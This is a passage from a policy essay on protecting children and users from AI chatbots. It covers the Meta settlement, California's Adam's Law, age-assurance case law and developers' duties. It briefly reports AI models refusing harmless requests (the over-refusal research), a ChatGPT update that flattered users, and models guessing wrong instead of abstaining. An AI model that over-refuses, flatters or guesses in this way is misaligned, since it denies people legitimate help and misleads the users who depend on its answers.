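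All of this works only for accounts that Meta recognises as belonging to teenagers. Within a year, the company must be able to distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults with specified levels of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The public will probably not see the auditor's reports. Most of the terms last ten years, so Meta cannot quietly drop them as it could a company policy.

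Both the money and the strength of the protections depend partly on Meta's competitors. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the assured payments at about $12.7 billion over ten years. The states will receive the other $5.3 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age assurance, and make matching payments. Half of that $5.3 billion depends on each company. (Bansal and Hendrix, who cite the settlement itself, also list Snap among the competitors.) If the competitors accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

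Meta justifies the condition by saying that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is plausible, but Meta also has a commercial interest in the condition, because it would lose less of its young audience if its rivals faced the same restrictions. The states now have a financial incentive worth several billion dollars to pursue those rivals. The settlement does not end the separate claims of school districts and individual users, such as the young woman known as K.G.M., whose case had already reached a jury verdict.

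### California's first chatbot law and a veto

CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) records that California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was enacted on 13 October 2025. Some of its duties protect users of any age. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing material about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

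The law's extra protections for minors are more limited. The operator must remind them every three hours to take a break, tell them they are talking to AI, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. These duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so a company that never asks users their age may owe a 15-year-old no more than it owes an adult, the same gap that COPPA left.

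Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill from the same session. In his veto message, reproduced in an analysis by the California Legislature, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but objected to effectively banning young people from using the technology. He promised to work the following year on another bill that would build on SB 243.

### Adam's Law

That bill became Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, two weeks after the Meta settlement. It covers more than apps sold as companions. Eichen and Leong explain that a general-purpose chatbot may qualify if it can remember past conversations and meet a user's social needs. The law does not cover chatbots that employers provide only to their own staff or that colleges offer solely for education.

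The law closes the gap in SB 243 by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to protect everyone as a minor, much as the British code does. When no age signal is available from a phone's operating system or app store, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the state's Attorney General has proposed regulations. The draft regulations would allow operators to estimate age from a face, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but asking for a birth date would not be enough.

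An adult on a British service can change a privacy setting at once. But under the text that CalMatters hosts, an operator that treats all users as minors may not change the parental defaults for anyone until it actually knows the person is not a child. An adult would therefore face a one-hour limit on each session and would have to prove their age to remove it. Few general-purpose services are likely to accept that, so most will probably check ages.

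Operators can also exclude children altogether. They must then determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it, but most of the law's other duties no longer apply. This may appeal to small companies, for which the full set of duties would be a heavy burden. Excluding children would also deprive teenagers of the service, which is close to the outcome Newsom objected to in AB 1064, except that each company would choose for itself.

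For operators that admit children, the law combines the three kinds of protection. Its defaults include the time limits and the bans on notifications and memory, which only a parent can change. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16. These controls are of little use to parents who don't know about them, so the operator must actively promote them and test with real families whether people can find and use the safety features.

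The *mandatory limits* mostly concern what the chatbot tells a child. Beyond the rules on self-harm and romance, operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or helping the child hide their use of it from parents. An operator that took reasonable measures could comply even if the chatbot sometimes failed. Operators also may not use what a child reveals about themselves in conversation to target advertising, sell children's personal information, or design the safety controls in a way that undermines users' choices. This last rule resembles the ICO's standard on nudges.

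If the operator concludes that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. If the 15-year-old in the companion app mentions hurting herself within the first hour, this duty matters more for her than the session limit.

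The operator must complete a *risk assessment* before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must evaluate the likelihood of harms, including physical, financial and severe psychological harm, and explain how it tested for them. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. An earlier version of the bill also imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, similar to Woods and Perrin's idea. Lawmakers removed that duty and an express right to punitive damages before the final vote.

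The duties begin in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect |
| 1 July 2027 | Protective defaults, limits on chatbots' behaviour, advertising rules and risk assessments |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for operators' first test of their safety features with families, and for the Attorney General's public complaints system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for existing large operators' first independent audit, with another every two years |
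| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with revenue under $500 million |

The audit exemption is large. Nomi, which has seven staff, and most other specialised companion apps presumably earn far less than $500 million a year. The companies whose safeguards eSafety found weakest may therefore go without an outside audit until 2032, though the other duties apply to them from 2027. Large operators must send the Attorney General a summary of each audit and publish a shorter one. The Attorney General can request the full report for cause, but it stays confidential.

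Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families have narrower claims. They can sue over the crisis protocol, the defaults and the chatbot's behaviour, but not over a missing audit or a poor risk assessment. A claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress.

### New York and Colorado

New York regulated companion chatbots before California did. Its first law on them, in force since November 2025, applies equally to children and adults. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. They must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. The reminders leave users to decide what to do, but they also reach lonely adults, and no one has to prove their age.

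Colorado's 2026 law goes further than California's on age. It requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, whether or not the service could act as a companion. Many state chatbot laws protect minors only if the operator knew or should have known their age. Based on the draft regulations that Colorado's Attorney General released in August 2026, Eichen and Leong expect companies to be able to use largely the same methods in Colorado and California.

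## The view that users and parents should carry most of the responsibility

Magid's booklet and Section 230 were both based on the idea that families should decide what protection they needed, and many people want AI policy to start there too. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, argues that parents are "best suited to guide the online experience for their children". Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues that solutions to most worries about children and chatbots "should start with parents". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that parents already have tools at every level, from the internet provider to the individual app.

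Few supporters of this view would free companies from every duty. For example, Ambrose wants policymakers to address how chatbots respond to suicidal children. The disagreement is mostly about who should make choices on which reasonable people differ.

### Four arguments

One argument is that users and parents know things that companies do not:

1. The same feature or answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, depending on their purpose and circumstances.
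2. Users know their own purpose and circumstances, and parents know their children, much better than a company does.
3. Whoever knows most about a risk is usually best placed to decide how to handle it.
4. Therefore users and parents should decide which protections apply.

A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone considering suicide. Families also have different preferences. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* points out that some parents would be content with an alert if their child talked about self-harm, while others want tighter control.

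The second premise is only partly true because, although a parent knows the child, the company can see the conversation. The same think tank describes a Texas couple who had banned social media at home and set Apple's controls to block any app rated above 12+. Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+, so their autistic son could download it at 15. The parents' decision suited their son, but it relied on a rating they had no part in choosing. The America First Policy Institute takes the case as evidence that voluntary measures have failed and that parents need better tools.

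The argument from learning concerns what happens when protection ends:

1. Adults have to handle online risks without supervision.
2. People learn to do this largely by meeting risks they can manage.
3. Protection that removes those risks also removes the practice.
4. Therefore children should meet more risk, with less supervision, as they grow up.

*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, an article from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, raises a similar concern. It is sceptical of age rules for chatbots and says the deeper question is how to help children become capable adults. But this argument depends on the risk being manageable. A 14-year-old may learn something from a rude stranger or a chatbot's wrong answer, but nobody has to be encouraged to hurt themselves in order to become a capable adult. The goal of preparing children for adulthood is also at least as consistent with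 safe defaults that loosen with age as with no defaults.

A third argument appeals to the right of adults to choose, and goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859):

1. Competent adults are entitled to take risks that fall mainly on themselves.
2. Many uses of AI, such as confiding in a companion chatbot, carry risks of this kind.
3. Therefore companies and governments may warn adults about these uses but should not prevent them.

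The argument that adults have a right to choose counts most strongly against mandatory limits for adults. It does not count against a default that an adult can easily change, since the adult still chooses, and it does not cover someone who uses AI to defraud others. Children are a harder case, because supporters usually transfer the right to choose to the parents, and a parent's choice is not the teenager's own.

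The last argument is about cost:

1. A protection that covers everyone imposes costs on everyone, including people who were never in danger.
2. Measures aimed at the people in danger impose costs on fewer people.
3. If the narrower measures protect those people about as well, they are better overall.
4. Narrower measures do protect them about as well.
5. Therefore policymakers should prefer narrower measures.

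The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Reno* when it preferred filters to criminal bans. Opponents reject the fourth premise, which is an empirical claim. *Online Safety Controls*, a background paper for a California State Assembly hearing, describes the existing tools as "underused, difficult to navigate, often ineffective". Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told US lawmakers that parental controls were "the very, very minimum", according to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*.

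### Why risk and opportunity rise together

The best-known evidence for the argument from learning comes from Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics. In a 2010 study of British 12- to 17-year-olds, she and Ellen Helsper found that teenagers who took up more online opportunities also encountered more risks. Teenagers with better online skills also encountered more risks, apparently because they did more online.

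Children can also encounter risks online without being harmed. The EU Kids Online survey, which Livingstone directed, questioned about 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in 25 European countries in 2010. Around four in ten had encountered at least one of the risks on its list, such as seeing sexual images or talking to strangers, but only 12% said that something online had bothered or upset them.

These findings are a good reason to doubt policies that protect children simply by keeping them offline, because children would probably lose some of the benefits of being online too. They also suggest that a regulator should not count every encounter with a risk as a failure.

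These findings are much less informative about design duties. The correlation between benefits and risks compares children who do a lot online with children who do little, and does not show that each feature brings the two in a fixed proportion. A service that stops strangers from messaging a 12-year-old removes a risk while still letting her do homework and talk to her friends. Livingstone herself has worked with the 5Rights Foundation on guidance for designing services around children's rights.

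Benefit and risk may be harder to separate in a companion chatbot because its constant availability contributes to both. The surveys predate these products, so they cannot show how much of the benefit would remain with a safer design.

### Parental tools and civil liberties

Not everyone who opposes strong design mandates wants parents in charge. ITIF favours parental tools and transparency, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to how governments and companies protect people, which can include parental permission.

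The CHATBOT Act, a bill Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, divides supporters of this view. It would let parents set time limits on a child's chatbot, adjust privacy settings, and turn off rewards and push notifications. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents. The EFF's Mullin (2026) opposes it in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The government doesn't require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and the EFF sees no reason to require it for asking an AI assistant the same question. Under the bill, parents could let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account.

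The EFF also argues that the bill would push companies towards checking ages, even though the bill says it does not require this. A company cannot treat minors differently without some idea of which users are minors, and it would need to check that the adult giving permission is the parent. A rule meant to strengthen families can therefore involve as much identity checking as one that restricts them.

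Ambrose proposes a "child flag". Congress would require operating systems to let parents mark a device's user as underage, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Adults without children would not have to do anything, and nobody would have to show identification. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, by contrast, has the operating system ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account.

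Parents need to turn on the flag only once per device, which is much less work than constant supervision. But it is opt-in, so it does not protect children whose parents never turn it on. It also marks age-restricted content for blocking, which would not by itself change how an ordinary chatbot talks to a lonely teenager.

Ambrose also advises policymakers against requiring age checks for all users, restricting content, banning chatbots for minors or regulating time limits, though she wants platforms to offer parents time limits. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed a month after her paper came out, sets a default limit that parents can change. Both ITIF and California would give parents the final say on time limits, but they disagree about what should happen when parents don't choose one.

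### Age checks that cover adults

A service cannot identify which users are children without learning something about the adults. The EFF's main objection to the Meta settlement, which Greene (2026) makes in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, is that both minors and adults will have to undergo age estimation. In the earlier *EFF Statement on Meta Settlement* (2026), he warned that the extra data would expose users to breaches and government requests, and that states could use it in criminal investigations of abortion or gender-affirming care.

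Breaches are a real danger. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor. Some of those users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. The claim that prosecutors might use age data in abortion cases is so far a prediction.

Supporters of age checks reply that how much data a check needs depends on the method. When California defended its design code, it gave the court evidence of methods that would need no additional data, and in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) the Ninth Circuit criticised the trial judge for assuming that companies would have to collect more. A service that knows how long someone has had an account, for example, may need nothing else to conclude that the person is an adult. But a company that infers age from behaviour must analyse that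 behaviour, which some adults will regard as surveillance even if the company stores nothing new.

Less intrusive methods also make mistakes. ABC News reported in June 2025 that, in early results from an Australian government trial, face-scanning software estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. An 18-month error is enough to make a 17-year-old look like an adult. The US standards agency NIST tested six programs in 2024, and the most accurate had an average error of about three years on visa photographs. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men.

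A company cannot work out from those averages alone how many people it will misclassify, because that also depends on its users' ages and where it sets the cut-off. In an invented example, a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and it misclassifies 5% of each group. It treats 45,000 adults as children and 5,000 children as adults. If it raises the cut-off to catch more of the children, it will misclassify more adults.

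The errors would mostly affect people close to the cut-off age. Software seldom mistakes a 45-year-old for a 17-year-old, but it may well mistake a 20-year-old for one. People who are misjudged can usually appeal with an identity document, as Discord's users did, but this can bring back the privacy risk that face scans were supposed to avoid.

This matters little if a misclassified adult is given a private account, but a great deal if they lose access to a service.

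### Paxton and the end of the preference for filters

For two decades, the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions on pornography gave opponents of age checks their best legal argument, which was that if parents could install filters, the government had to show that filters would not be enough. The main authority is now *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld a Texas age-check law by six votes to three.

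The law covers commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check that visitors are adults, using government identification or transaction records. The trial judge had blocked the law, partly because encouraging parents to install filters would restrict speech less.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that states' power to keep children from material that is obscene for children includes the power to ask for proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, he wrote, but "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". He concluded that the burden on adults is therefore incidental and that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Unlike the strict scrutiny the Court applied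 in 2004, this test does not require the state to choose the least restrictive method.

That removed the legal advantage that filters had had since *Reno*. Texas did not have to prove that parents would fail to install them. The Court said its earlier cases were different because they involved laws that banned adults as well as children from the material. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* says this distinction is hard to reconcile with precedent, because it allows courts to test burdens on speech more leniently than bans.

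*Paxton* still has limited reach because it depends on a kind of speech that adults have a right to see and children do not. Most of what people say on social media or to a chatbot is lawful for a 15-year-old too, so a state would need more than *Paxton*'s reasoning to justify restricting it.

Critics expected courts to take that step. Techdirt, a technology blog that opposes these laws, had warned that approval of age checks would spread beyond pornography. In June 2026, it reported that the federal appeals court for Ohio had ruled for that state's social media law. The law stops some platforms from letting under-16s open accounts without a parent's permission, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). In an October filing previewing its appeal to the Supreme Court, NetChoice argued that the law restricts "massive quantities of constitutionally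 protected speech", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). The Supreme Court has also let Texas enforce a law that requires app stores to get parental consent before minors download apps, as Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reports.

### NetChoice v. Bonta

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, the state's 2022 version of the British code, resembles the AI laws more closely because it regulates design for all kinds of online services. NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and a federal judge blocked all of it in September 2023. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted most of that order in August 2024, but the trial judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025. On 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled a second time and reached very different conclusions about different parts of the law.

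NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, asking the court to block the law for everyone rather than find it unconstitutional as applied to a particular company. In such a case, the challenger must describe the full range of the law's applications and show that a substantial number are unconstitutional relative to the legitimate ones. California pointed out that children may use services for hailing rides, buying tickets or sending money, which publish little speech of their own. NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content, so the court lifted the order against the law as a whole.

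The court also lifted the order blocking the age estimation requirement. A company can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the privacy protections that the law requires for children, and the court noted that this choice does not openly restrict content. The judges sent the requirement back for more evidence about how it would work and did not rule that it was constitutional.

Restrictions on using children's data and on manipulative design remained blocked because they were too vague. The law prohibited uses of data "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and California offered clear examples, such as recommending gambling. The court thought the difficult cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. Some of the restrictions allowed exceptions in the "best interests of children". The judges reasoned that a family court can apply that standard after hearing evidence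 about one child, but a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

This is a serious problem for American lawmakers who want to copy Britain, whose code begins with the child's best interests, but less so for a law that specifies a particular setting. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists high-privacy defaults among the requirements that the order no longer blocks, along with explanations suited to a child's age and a signal when someone is monitoring the child. The requirement to assess and reduce risks to children is still blocked. The Ninth Circuit left that part of the original order in place in 2024 because the requirement would make companies give opinions about potentially harmful content. Opponents of the risk assessments in Adam's Law could try a similar argument, though those assessments concern what a company's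 own chatbot does.

Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice says five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the decision a "critical win", according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Johnson (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the law for Common Sense Media, agrees with him in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. NetChoice's count leaves out the provisions it did not challenge separately, including the defaults, and a seventh provision it did challenge, which requires companies to enforce their own policies. The court did not rule on that seventh provision but, by Cooley's reading, lifted the order blocking it.

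The case is back before the trial judge, and these rulings are preliminary. Enforcement may also be delayed. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that California agreed to pause it temporarily when NetChoice last renewed its challenge, and could do so again.

Other courts have since asked for the same kind of evidence. On 15 October 2026, the federal appeals court for Georgia rejected a facial challenge to a law that requires social media platforms to check every user's age and get parental consent for under-16s. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge* (2026) reports that NetChoice had not even given a full list of its members that the law covers. A company with better evidence about its own service could still win a challenge to the law.

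### Lawful speech that disappears anyway

A settlement can restrict speech without a court deciding whether a law could impose the same restriction. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, who fears that Meta's duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead the company to remove material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. Users who lose access to such material may have no way to challenge the terms, because Meta agreed to them. Greene adds that Meta has had trouble applying its own categories of inappropriate content, which state attorneys general now seem able to enforce.

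Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media supports the settlement's "safety-by-default rules", time limits and age assurance, though she calls it imperfect. Ruane also considers some changes reasonable, such as limits on notifications at night, but objects that a teenager may sometimes need an exception. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds. A rule about which subjects are suitable for a 16-year-old can remove a great deal of information from the service, unlike switching off a notification, which removes none. Critics have not yet shown how much lawful material the settlement will remove, because it took effect only in August 2026.

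### Parents who can read the messages

Supporters of parental tools sometimes overlook the loss of privacy these tools can cause, because it falls on the teenager. A Nebraska law requires social platforms to give parents tools to monitor minors' messages with other users. A judge allowed the state to enforce part of it, and NetChoice appealed in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026). Such monitoring also exposes the teenager's friends, whose own parents may not have agreed to it. Greene similarly criticizes the Meta settlement for letting parents relax the limits only if they also receive a great deal of information about their teenager's activity and contacts.

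Teenagers seem to dislike being watched. In 2018, Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews of parental control apps written by children and teenagers, and 76% gave the app a single star. People who post reviews are often annoyed, so the figure cannot represent all teenagers. The Girl Scout study from the early internet, in which few girls told their parents about harassment, better illustrates the practical danger. A teenager who knows that a parent will read her conversation with a chatbot may likewise say nothing about self-harm, or move to an app the parent doesn't know about.

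The reply is that some parents do need to know quickly. An alert about an immediate danger reveals much less than access to every conversation. Adam's Law takes this approach, with an exception for children whom an alert would endanger. The exception matters most to teenagers whose parents are part of the problem, but it requires the company to judge a family it doesn't know.

### Refusals of legitimate requests

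A cautious AI model may refuse to help someone who has a good reason for asking, a problem that older internet rules rarely caused. The argument from local knowledge is strongest in these cases, because a nurse who asks about lethal doses has information the model lacks about why she is asking.

Researchers call this over-refusal. In *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues tested models with prompts that looked harmful but were not. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. So some of a model's apparent safety may be a general reluctance to answer, which harms some users while protecting others.

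The researchers chose prompts near the boundary, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to everyday use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model refused well under 1% of the harmless requests in its own test. Refusals may be rare overall but common for people whose work involves drugs, violence, sex or computer security. These measurements are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

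Developers reply that a model can give a partial answer instead of a full one or a refusal. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stayed within safety limits. The model might tell the nurse how an overdose damages the liver and where to find clinical guidance, without giving an exact dose.

Errors in age estimation can make the problem worse. OpenAI said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would default to its under-18 version when it was unsure of a user's age, and that adults would be able to prove their age. An adult mistaken for a teenager would then face restrictions meant for minors.

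A developer could instead follow the argument from local knowledge and take users' word for who they are. But anyone can claim to be a nurse, including the person the refusal was meant to protect. If the developer asks for proof, the nurse has to give up some of her privacy to get an answer.

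## The view that developers should make AI safe without relying on users

Supporters of this view accept that developers will sometimes misjudge a request like the nurse's, but they think this is better than relying on every user to notice every danger. Even in its strongest form, the view still blames people who set out to do harm, such as a fraudster who writes scam emails with a chatbot. On prevention, it holds that a developer has not finished making a product safe if the product is safe only when its users are careful.

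The argument has four premises: one design choice reaches every user, the developer can see patterns of harm that no single user can see, users don't have enough attention to check everything, and a company that can blame its users has less reason to fix its product. If all four are true, work on the model should usually prevent more harm than the same amount of work on teaching people to use it.

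### One change reaches every user

Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and each sees a five-second warning ten times a day. Reading it every time would take them about 139,000 hours a day in total, and people who are tired or in a hurry will skip it. If the developer can instead train the model out of the behaviour the warning describes, it does the work once and protects tired and alert users equally.

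But a developer's mistakes also reach everyone. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research on the companion app Replika. After Replika's maker changed the companions' behaviour without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in the users' online community rose roughly fivefold. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and then withdrew it. Careful users could not have stopped the update, and the withdrawal reached everyone too. The developer's choices, good or bad, therefore matter more than any one user's.

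The premise about attention supports asking less of users, but not asking nothing of them. A customer who ignores a hundred routine warnings might still read one that appears only before an unusually large payment. Some checks also require the user, such as whether advice about a medicine fits an illness she has not mentioned. Lange argues more narrowly that someone who learns at sign-up that a chatbot tends to agree with people will probably forget it or assume that the current conversation is an exception.

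### How much checking a model leaves to its users

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it can respond with "I don't know" or with a guess. The developer's training strongly affects which response it gives, and the user has to deal with the result.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with questions on subjects such as health, law and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and missing answers. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

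A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, and the two figures together give a rough idea of what a user would see on 100 of these questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers among those right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 1 in 25 |
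| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 38 | 1 in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 1 in 5 |

(The numbers are rounded.)

Wrong answers usually look much like right ones, so a person who needs to be certain has to check them all. With Opus, that means checking about 82 answers to find 17 mistakes. With Argon, it means checking 50 answers to find two, but the person also has to look elsewhere for answers to the other half of the questions. A nurse looking up a dose would probably prefer Argon because no answer is safer than a wrong one, whereas someone preparing for a pub quiz might prefer Opus because it answers more questions. In both cases, the developer has already determined how much work the user has to do.

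An update can also change that work suddenly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on an earlier version of the test fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 50% to 59% came with the next Astra model, and users had done nothing differently in either case.

These questions are difficult, and the firm has removed ones that had become too easy, so models probably make mistakes at a lower rate in everyday use. A developer cannot choose any rate it likes, but Carbon had the highest net score of any model in October while guessing far less than most of its rivals, so a capable model does not have to guess often. Competition is one reason models guess often. Most tests give credit for right answers without penalising wrong ones, which Artificial Analysis (2025) argues has encouraged companies to train models to attempt every question.

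As models make fewer mistakes, users have less need to check their answers, but they may also become less watchful for the mistakes that remain. A user who has to check 25 answers to find one mistake has less reason to keep checking, and may miss the one that matters.

Users also need honest figures to decide how much to check. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, a few hours later, as 2%. OpenAI said its corrections gave the best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis use different measures, so the figures from both can be accurate. Still, a customer who saw only "2%" might reasonably decide that checking was a waste of time.

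### Harms that appear only across many conversations

A user whose delusions grow over several weeks may see nothing wrong with any single AI reply. The change is easier to detect in months of records from many users, which only the company running the service has. Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, uses cases like this to argue that developers owe their users duties like those of a fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions for a person who has to trust them, and must put that person's interests first.

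According to Lange, the developer of an AI assistant becomes a fiduciary when three conditions hold. The developer controls things that matter greatly to users, such as what the assistant remembers and when it intervenes in a crisis. Users cannot protect themselves against bad decisions about these things, because they cannot inspect the training or the data. And they come to rely on the assistant over time. The relationship is fiduciary because the developer invites this reliance by designing an assistant that appears to act for the user; power alone would not be enough. The developer would remain a fiduciary even if its terms of service denied any promise to act for the user.

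The developer then has four duties:

- **Loyalty:** it must not put its interest in keeping people engaged ahead of their own interests.
- **Care:** it must make competent decisions, and find out what it needs to know to make them.
- **Candour:** it must tell users about important facts and changes, and must not build a companion that promises a permanence the company will not provide.
- **Good faith:** it must use its power to revise the assistant only for purposes that users could reasonably expect.

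The duty of care covers delusions and growing dependency. A developer that could have detected such a pattern but did not look has failed in this duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. If the developer argues that monitoring would cost too much, Lange wants independent reviewers to examine its data and its costs. The developer also may not design a system so that it cannot see the harm and then use privacy as an excuse. A real concern for privacy does limit the duty, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer's concern is real.

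Lange warns that this obligation to know is "also a form of power over the user", because the developer has to observe people more closely to detect what they can't detect themselves. In the case of the 15-year-old, the company could also use the records that reveal her growing dependence on a companion to learn what keeps her talking. Some of this danger is avoidable. A company can learn from pooled records that three-hour late-night conversations often go badly, and change the product for everyone without identifying anyone. But to alert the girl's mother, it has to know which user is in trouble.

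Lange's version of the developer's responsibility is much less paternalistic than opponents of the view might expect, because the duty of good faith restrains developers who think they know what is best for users. Suppose a company decides that people would be better off with an assistant that disagrees with them more, and imposes this on existing users. Lange considers that a breach of the duty even if the company is right, announces the change in advance and loses money by it. He accepts changes that the law requires to protect children.

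In 2019, the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an older proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". They argued that a company that earns money from attention has a conflict of interest built into its business, and that the label could take the place of stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his claim about fiduciary duties to assistants people use over long periods, and by presenting it as an addition to regulation. He also follows fiduciary law in holding that if a company cannot remove such a conflict, or stop it from affecting decisions, it must give up the activity. That would threaten any companion app whose maker trains it to maximise the time users spend on it. The maker would then have a strong reason to set up a review committee and declare the conflict solved, a risk Lange acknowledges.

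Lange's argument also does not settle what a developer owes to employees whose company chose the assistant for them, or to people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Where one company trains a model and another runs the app, in his view each has the duties that match what it controls, which brings his position closer to the third view.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries who is most vulnerable to AI's risks and who should address them. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions repeatedly and sees the group's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave ratings and reasons in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

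The study covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They scored seven groups on two five-point scales, one from "not at all vulnerable" to "extremely vulnerable" and the other from "not at all responsible" to "primarily responsible".

Users and the wider public had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the experts considered them at most moderately responsible. (Elsewhere in the paper, Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as "moderate to high" for many risks, which does not match the ratings they report.) Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most risks. One expert wrote that people affected by AI "lack both the agency and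 systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Another compared developers to social media platforms, which the expert thought should be held more responsible for misinformation than the individuals who share it.

The argument for making AI safe without relying on users is hard to dispute for some risks. If someone uses a model to design a weapon, the misuse is deliberate and the victims may never have used the product, so public caution would prevent very little. The argument is weaker for overreliance on a chatbot, because the person at risk is in the conversation and can sometimes leave it.

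However, the study is weak evidence about what works. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards were effective, so an expert could rate developers "primarily responsible" without knowing of anything developers could do that would help. The ratings also combined whether a group ought to act, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm, so a score of 5 might reflect blame more than any belief about prevention. Saeri and colleagues call disagreement about responsibility "largely normative", meaning that more data would not resolve it.

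The 272 opinions are also not independent, because the experts saw one another's answers. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. The experts specialized in AI risk and may not know much about how teenagers or office workers behave. Experts have been wrong about this kind of question before, as many seem to have been about internet safety lessons.

### A company that can blame its users

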